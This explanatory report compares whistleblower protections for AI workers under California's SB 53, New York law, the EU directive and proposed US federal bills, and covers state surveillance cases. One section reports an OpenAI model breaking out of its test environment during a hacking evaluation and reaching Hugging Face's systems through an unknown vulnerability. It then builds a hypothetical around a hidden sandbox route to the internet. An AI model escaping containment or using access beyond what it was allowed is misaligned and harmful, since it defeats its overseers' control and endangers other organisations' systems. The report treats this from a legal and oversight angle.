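- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a lot of serious harm. If criminals direct a model to shut down a hospital network, the attack doesn't qualify, no matter how many patients die, because it has human oversight. If a chatbot encourages hundreds of users to hurt themselves over a year, that doesn't qualify either, because there is no single incident. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information already publicly available in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*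 (2026).

A covered employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press was too pessimistic when it reported that the Act mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The Act requires reasonable cause, not proof, but she is right that the scale of harm is hard to estimate. A tester who finds that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen can't easily say whether an attack would injure twenty people or two thousand.

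Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, protects a covered employee's reports to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A company may not use a contract to prevent these reports, which addresses part of the letter's complaint about confidentiality agreements. The list does not include newspapers, even in an emergency. LawAI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law directs intelligence employees with urgent concerns to Congress, so it would be strange if an AI company could punish an employee for reporting there.

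Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the reporter every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. This makes it hard for a manager to keep a concern from the board, but the reporter may not stay anonymous. If only four people ran a test, the company can probably guess which of them complained about it, and LawAI notes that the Act doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter.

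The Act also lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with a weak hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company dismisses her.

An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Tech Policy Press criticises the Act for leaving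 the remedies unclear, which could make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

The Act does less to ensure that anyone acts on a warning. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course. A covered employee can lawfully tell the attorney general that their company is about to release a legal but dangerous model, though the company would still decide whether to release it.

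Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also doubt that officials would understand such a report. They cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and people who distrust the government may have been more likely to answer. The attorney general's office has since said it was hiring an AI expert. Its first annual report on covered employees' disclosures is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the public doesn't yet know how many people have used the law.

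### What the late amendments removed

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as every employee. Legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, legislators:

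- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm;
- allowed false statements about risk if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances;
- dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Removing contractors' protection matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. Ganz and Koch point out that outside evaluation organisations lost their protection too. Such an organisation may find that a model can help make a biological weapon, see the developer ignore the finding, and be unable to tell a regulator because it signed a nondisclosure agreement. LawAI thinks that some long-term, full-time contractors could persuade a court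 that they are employees, but few people would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies wanted to keep their trade secrets safe. Protecting trade secrets would be a good reason to limit disclosures to the press, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because the Act protects only reports to officials or inside the company. Reports to the attorney general are also exempt from public records requests, according to the committee's analysis.

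### California's rule for every employee

Employees outside the safety team can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It bars employers from punishing any employee for telling a government agency, or someone with authority inside the company, about what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). It also protects employees who testify to a public body conducting an inquiry or refuse to take part in illegal conduct.

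On its own, this law covers only reports of illegal conduct, which is the weakness the letter's signatories complained about. SB 53 partly fixes this by making more conduct illegal. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Any employee can report a breach of these duties.

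Suppose a large developer's framework promises that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. The company falls behind schedule and skips the test. A software engineer who doesn't work on safety notices and tells the attorney general. Skipping the test now breaks the law, so she doesn't have to estimate how many people the model might kill. Before 2026, the company would only have broken a promise, and she might have had no protection. The main limitation is that companies write their own frameworks. If the company had promised only to "consider appropriate testing", she would have much less to report.

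The California Department of Industrial Relations says that an employer who retaliates may have to give the whistleblower her job back and pay her lost wages. The employer may also have to pay her a civil penalty of up to $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue of $500 million. Legal fees and a public trial are probably a stronger deterrent.

Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, and a company could claim that its unpublished test results are trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces this danger by giving people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an employee who sends the same results to a journalist.

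Federal law otherwise protects employees only in particular fields. Employees of listed companies may be protected when they report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. This protection could cover an employee of Google's parent, Alphabet, who reports that the company lied to shareholders about a model's safety. Congress has not yet passed a general law to protect AI whistleblowers, though a bill is pending.

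### New York after the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but accounts conflict on whether it protects whistleblowers. The National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation against employees who report serious risks to the developer or the attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed that ban.

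New York's final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own, as Cooley says. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also reports that the final Act has no such protection, but dates its removal to an earlier stage than Cooley does. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, explained that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

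Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and the employee doesn't have to work on safety. Since 2022, the law has also protected former employees and individual independent contractors. A contractor who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could therefore be protected in New York, but probably not in California.

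Section 740 normally protects an employee who goes to a public body only if she has first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if she reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence. California has no such requirement. An employee who wins under section 740 can get her job back, lost pay and legal fees, and sometimes punitive damages.

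In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, where they can remain anonymous. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says she was interested in violations of state and federal law, including laws on data security and hacking. In November she announced a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

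The portal gives workers a place to report, but the appeal didn't change section 740. A worker who writes to the attorney general without telling her supervisor could lose her protection if the company later identifies her and none of the exceptions applies. From January, the RAISE Act will prohibit false statements connected with a company's safety framework, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and this will make some reports easier to justify. The Act gives nobody a right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would still bring her claim under section 740.

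### The European directive and the AI Office

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. It also protects whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true when they report it. Their motive doesn't matter, and they can't sign away their rights in a contract.

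The employee may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Public authorities normally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

The directive protects a person who goes to the press in any of these situations:

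- she reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would expose her to retaliation or probably wouldn't deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

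Of the three systems, this comes closest to the letter's request about publication as a last resort. The whistleblower first decides whether to inform the public, and a court can later examine whether her grounds were reasonable. In California, the company or officials make that decision.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. On the same date, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, had opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Before 2 August 2026, the directive protected people who used the channel only if their report also concerned another field that the directive covered.

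Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no US agency has the expertise to understand them, but this is risky. If a company dismisses an engineer in San Francisco for doing so, a Californian court will normally apply Californian law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among its recipients, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of US federal, state or local law, not EU law. The engineer would be safer if she also reported a breach of SB 53 to the California attorney general, although the company could still claim that it dismissed her over her report to the AI Office.

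The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that looks lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, but it doesn't cover every danger. It also doesn't change national rules on classified information. If a developer and a government laboratory test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the government classifies the results, a tester can't use the directive to justify giving them to a newspaper. The same exclusion limits how much the directive helps employees who discover state surveillance.

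### One misreported test under the three systems

Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer gives a new model 100 tasks that a person would have to complete to make a biological weapon. The model gives usable expert-level help on 40 of them. In its published safety report, the company gives the number as four and concludes that the model poses no serious risk. The tester asks her manager to correct the report, and he tells her to drop the matter.

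In California she is probably a covered employee, since assessing this risk is her job. She could report a catastrophic danger, but it would be easier to report a false statement about catastrophic risk, because then she wouldn't have to predict casualties. The company might reply that it left out 36 answers because the same information was available online. If leaving them out was reasonable and in good faith, the company broke no law. She would still be protected if she had good grounds to believe it had, for example if nobody had told her about the exclusion and the published report didn't mention it.

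If she worked in New York, her conversation with the manager would probably satisfy the requirement to notify the employer, as long as he had time to correct the report. She could then use the attorney general's portal. Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January, she would have to rely on the danger to public health or on another law, such as the state's ban on deceptive business practices.

If she worked in Paris, she could go directly to the AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results, so a false record would probably breach it. If the AI Office took no appropriate action in time, she could go to the press. She might be able to go to the press immediately if the model was already on sale, although she would have to justify calling the danger imminent or manifest.

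| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her strongest ground | A false statement about catastrophic risk | A danger to public health; from January 2027, also a breach of the RAISE Act | A breach of the AI Act |
| Must she tell the company first? | No | Normally yes | No |
| Would an outside contractor be protected? | Probably not | Yes, if an individual | Yes |
| May she go to the press? | No | No | Yes, under the directive's conditions |

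Her evidence is a problem under all three systems because the test logs contain the model's advice on making a weapon. She should normally give officials the scores first and let them request the logs through a secure channel. If she went to a newspaper in Paris, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that everything she disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach. The two sets of figures would probably be necessary, but the model's weapon-making advice would not.

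She also has to be careful about copying files. Richard Boyle, the Australian tax official, lost his claim of immunity because the law there protected his disclosure but not his preparations for it. The EU directive protects people from liability for obtaining the information, unless they committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so a Californian company might dismiss the tester for copying the logs and deny that her report was the reason.

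### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI shows how difficult such disputes can be. The company dismissed her as vice president for product policy in January 2026. Landymore, drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, writes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her reply that the allegation was "absolutely false".

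The public can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that wants to remove a critic can look for misconduct, and the critic may in fact have committed some. A court would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other employees accused of the same thing. OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

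The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal before the company has to justify itself. Under the more generous EU directive, she only has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds. New York's section 740 gives the employer a defence if it acted for reasons other than the report, but contains no presumption of retaliation.

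Even the European presumption wouldn't help an employee whose objection the law doesn't protect. SB 53 would probably not cover Beiermeister's objection to sexual content in a chatbot, even if it was the real reason for her dismissal, because it wasn't a warning about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reported what she reasonably believed was a breach of the law, for example that the company was illegally exposing children to the material. An employee can still lose her job for saying only that a lawful product is a bad idea.

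## What would the proposed US federal laws on AI whistleblowers change?

Whether the law protects an American who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model currently depends largely on the state she works in. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would give employees and contractors nationwide a federal right to warn officials about serious dangers, without a threshold like SB 53's fifty casualties or billion dollars in damage. It would not protect disclosures to the press, and one phrase in it could exclude the employees who report dangers earliest.

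### What the bill protects

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The House companion bill is H.R. 3460. Grassley's office says he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive the year before about the company's restrictive confidentiality agreements.

Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employer may not punish someone for reporting what she reasonably believes is one of the following:

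- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone obtain state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means.

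Under the bill, an employee can more easily get protection for reporting a security vulnerability that could let someone steal a model than for warning that the model itself is dangerous. For example, an engineer might find that a dismissed contractor's password still gives access to the weights of her company's new model. To be protected for reporting this, she wouldn't have to show that the company broke a law, that anyone would get hurt or that managers ignored her.

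The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. It has no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it applies to far more than frontier developers. Covered workers may report to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. SB 53 leaves some doubt about whether an employee may report to Congress, and this bill would remove that doubt.

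Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the Labor Department. If it reaches no final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her bad faith, she can sue in federal court, with a right to a jury trial. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill borrows its procedure and burdens of proof from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers, which gives workers only 90 days to complain to the department. The bill allows several years for a lawsuit, but an employee who misses the 90-day deadline might be unable to sue.

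No contract could take these rights away, and an employer couldn't make a whistleblower go through private arbitration first. A non-disparagement agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI could not lawfully stop him from writing to a senator, though it might still stop him from criticising the company in public.

### How far the wording reaches

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. It doesn't protect an employee who hacks into a colleague's account for evidence, and normally doesn't protect one who gives classified information to an official who lacks clearance. Breaking a confidentiality agreement probably doesn't make a report unlawful, because the bill overrides contracts that would remove its protection.

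Trade secrets are a harder problem. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing them only when they report a suspected violation of law, so it may not help an employee who warns about a dangerous model that breaks no law. Her employer could then argue that sending officials its test results was unlawful, and that the bill doesn't protect her. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but she would be safer describing the danger and letting officials request the documents.

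The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. The appeals court in the case of the Park Police chief who spoke to *The Washington Post* considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not required a catastrophe. A tester could therefore report a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. She would probably not be protected if she reported only a general fear that future models will escape human control, because that harm is distant and she could not say how it would happen.

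The third phrase, "failure to appropriately respond", has drawn the most criticism. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse the bill for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which both support it but want it strengthened. They find no precedent for the phrase in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

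They overstate the burden somewhat, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. If her manager promises a review next quarter but the model goes on sale next week, her belief is plainly reasonable.

A more serious problem is that the employee who first notices a danger can't report a failure to respond to it, because nobody has had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill would let a company dismiss her for telling her manager about the danger, but not for complaining later that he had ignored her. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this. They might defend the phrase as a way to give companies the first chance to fix a problem, but New York's law does that more clearly by telling employees to notify a supervisor first. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the phrase, which would remove the difficulty.

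### The defence bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed AI whistleblower protections in amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorization bill. Congress reliably passes this bill each year, so a measure attached to it has a better chance than one on its own. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as "nearly identical" to those in the 2025 bill. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors.

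Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included whistleblower protection in a much larger draft. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has almost the same recipients, procedure and remedies as Grassley's bill. But it limits "AI violations" to breaches of federal law and leaves out security vulnerabilities.

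Section 113 may still protect reports of dangers through another provision. It covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If courts apply those paragraphs to private companies, an employee could report a danger regardless of how her employer responded. A company could argue that the paragraphs apply only to government staff. The employee would have the better argument, because the company's reading would make the reference almost useless to the people section 113 is meant to protect. But she would be taking a risk until a court agreed.

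The draft would also create new federal requirements, and employees could report breaches of them. For example, large developers would need licensed outside auditors and could face penalties for misleading the government about an audit. The sections on transparency and audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, but section 113 has no expiry date, so employees could keep the right to report breaches of duties that no longer exist.

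For the same three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) explains that this would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. General employment laws would still apply, including those that protect whistleblowers in California and New York. But if a Californian employee relies on a breach of SB 53, the state might no longer be able to enforce the duty her company broke. Grassley's bill has no such provision, so it would add to state protection without replacing any of it.

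### Where the proposals stand

None of the three texts appears to have become law by early December 2026. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action on S. 1792 after its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate ordered amendment 6115 "to lie on the table", which means senators could still take it up. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

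Obernolte released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July he introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, says is drawn from the larger draft. The requirements listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) include audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, but not whistleblower protection, though the article may not list every requirement. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

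### Would a warning about OpenAI's tests have counted?

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during an evaluation of its hacking skills. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident soon affected the debate in Congress. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models.

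Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at OpenAI notices in June that the test environment has a hidden route to the internet. She tells her manager, who answers that the models will never find it. She then describes the flaw in a letter to the US attorney general, without attaching any code.

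Grassley's bill would probably protect her. The danger was specific, because she could identify the flaw, the models that might use it and the tests where they might do so. Her manager had dismissed the warning, so she could reasonably believe the company had failed to respond. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at another technology company doesn't threaten public safety. She could answer that models able to attack one company's systems might attack a hospital's next, and that nothing in the test environment would stop them.

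Her position would be much weaker if she had written to the attorney general without telling anyone at OpenAI, because the company would not yet have failed to respond. She also couldn't easily claim to be reporting a crime, since the models hadn't yet hacked anything. She might still qualify by reporting a security vulnerability, if she reasonably believed that an outsider could use the same route to copy the models. A flaw that only let the models escape would not clearly count, because the definition concerns people obtaining the technology.

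The defence bill amendment should produce the same results if its wording is as close to the 2025 bill as Sayidali and colleagues suggest. Under section 113, the outcome depends on whether the reference to the federal employees' law applies to private companies. If it does, the engineer is protected even if she told nobody at OpenAI first. If it doesn't, she needs evidence of a breach of federal law, such as the company hiding the flaw from the auditors the draft requires.

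| What the engineer did before the break-out | Grassley's bill and, probably, amendment 6115 | Section 113 of the Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Told her manager, who did nothing, then wrote to the attorney general | Probably protected | Protected if the reference to the federal employees' law applies to her; otherwise only if she reported a breach of federal law |
| Wrote to the attorney general first | Probably not, unless the flaw also exposed the models to theft | The same |
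| Gave the story to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

### Evaluators, shares and visas

The results would differ for someone who found the flaw while working for an outside evaluation organisation. Grassley's bill would bar her own organisation from dismissing her for telling the attorney general. But it wouldn't stop OpenAI from cutting off her access to its models in retaliation, because OpenAI doesn't employ or pay her. The bill also doesn't clearly protect her if she tells OpenAI about the flaw, because it covers internal reports only to people at her own employer.

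Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a company's unreleased AI system under a written agreement, and let them sue the developer directly. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Grassley and a co-author of the law complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law, and the Supreme Court later held that it also protected contractors' employees. This history is a persuasive reason to cover evaluators from the start, since companies hire them to find the dangers the bill addresses.

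Double back pay may also be worth less than it seems, because courts may not count shares. Self-reported figures put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares or similar rights. For such an engineer, out of work for a year, double back pay would come to about $557,000 if a court counted only her cash salary, or about $1.1 million if it also counted her shares. Courts have disagreed about how to treat shares that an employee has not yet earned, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to say explicitly that back pay includes equity.

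Foreign employees face another risk because many can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them. The proposal would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. An employee with credible evidence would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. The proposal cites the POWER Act as a direct precedent, but that is itself only a proposed law. The practical argument is better, since back pay does little for someone who has already had to leave the country.

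They would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws, ban agreements that discourage reporting, and let a court order a company to keep an employee in her job while her case continues. Companies that retaliate could face fines of up to one per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, and managers could go to prison.

### What employers could reasonably object to

Employers could object to the federal proposals over trade secrets and unfair use of the protection, the same objections that came up with SB 53.

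The concern about secrecy is weaker when the report goes to a law enforcement agency than when it goes to Congress. Grassley's bill lets an employee write to any of the 535 voting members of Congress and sets no rules for how they handle what they receive. A member could read a company's secrets aloud in a debate, and the Constitution would protect the member from a lawsuit. Security reports are especially sensitive, because a description of how to steal a model's weights could help a thief. Congress could reduce both risks by providing a secure channel and asking employees to send only what officials need to understand the problem.

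Mistaken reports are harder to prevent. The engineer who finds a route to the internet may not know that another team is monitoring it, and the company may have to spend weeks answering officials' questions. That burden is usually tolerable, since the bill requires reasonable grounds and officials can check the facts before they act. Employers have a stronger objection to the proposal to presume retaliation whenever they punish someone within 90 days of a report. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to gain this protection. The company could rebut the presumption with earlier performance reviews, but employers that kept poor records might keep people they had good reason to dismiss.

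The most contentious proposal is to protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would allow this when other channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, when there is an imminent and serious danger, or when the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They exclude classified information. The first two conditions are sensible, and they would have protected OpenAI's engineer if she had gone public after the attorney general ignored her letter. Fear of retaliation is too broad as a separate ground, because many employees could reasonably claim it before they had told anyone. The proposal also doesn't limit disclosures to what is necessary, so an employee with a good reason to publish a single test result might keep her protection after publishing the design of the whole model.

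## What happens when an AI company's employee exposes state surveillance?

On 20 January 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took company documents to the San Francisco office of EFF, the digital rights group. The documents showed how the NSA copied internet traffic at an AT&T building nearby.

Cindy Cohn writes in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that from mid-2003 Klein maintained the equipment connecting AT&T's fibre-optic network to the rest of the internet. The cables ran through a cabinet that copied the signal, sending one copy to its destination and the other into room 641A, which only workers with NSA clearance could enter. Klein knew the colleague who worked inside but had no clearance himself. He could therefore show that the NSA received a copy of everything passing through the cabinet, but not what it kept or read.

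Cohn was then legal director of EFF, which was suing AT&T. On 31 March, EFF gave the court Klein's sworn statement and the documents under seal. EFF had found him separate lawyers because he risked prosecution or a lawsuit from AT&T. When Cohn told the Justice Department about the documents, its lawyer warned her that papers without a secrecy marking could still be classified, that only the government could tell whether they were, and that EFF might be breaking the law by having them.

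Prosecutors never charged Klein, and the government appears never to have explained why. One likely reason is that he had no clearance and the papers were unmarked AT&T documents, so prosecutors would have struggled to prove he knew they contained classified information. A trial would also have confirmed the NSA's role while the government was asking a judge to dismiss EFF's lawsuit on the grounds that it would expose state secrets. Few employees who discover surveillance are in as good a position as Klein, who had also already retired, so AT&T couldn't fire him.

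In June 2006 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to EFF. Klein went to Washington to argue against immunity for the telephone companies, as E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying* reported. But in July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which let the attorney general have such lawsuits dismissed by certifying, for example, that the president had authorised the programme and that the government had assured the company in writing that it was lawful. Congress did not protect employees who exposed companies for helping the NSA. The case against AT&T ended in 2009 without a decision on whether the copying was legal, according to heise's *Wiring up Big Brother ... and fight*.

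### What AI and cloud companies have agreed to

AT&T gave the NSA access to people's messages. An AI company can help an agency search and interpret records that it already has.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The department wanted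 "any lawful use", so the dispute was partly about legal surveillance. An employee who objects to legal surveillance has much less protection than one who reports a crime.

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against one designation, finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November,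 when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so managers at other AI companies now have a strong reason not to want an engineer to raise the subject of surveillance.

OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI added on 2 March that the department may not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data. The department also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement.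 According to The Intercept (2026), the company's "muddled messaging" had raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI’s deal with the Department of Defense* asks what "intentionally" means for large datasets that incidentally include Americans' messages. An official who searches for an American by name is plainly monitoring that person on purpose, but one who finds an American's reply while searching for a foreign diplomat may not be. An engineer who sees only the results could easily mistake one kind of search for the other.

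OpenAI relies partly on its own staff to enforce these limits. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", so these employees may be the first to notice a violation. The company could then end the contract, but its published account describes no way for them to report to anyone outside the company. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the first version of the agreement had left legitimate questions unanswered, and that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies (TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*). Brown was commenting on published terms, which is much safer than revealing how an agency uses a model.

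In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require the largest AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about stolen models, security failures and worrying behaviour by their systems. None of the duties the article lists would require a company to report that the Pentagon itself was misusing a model.

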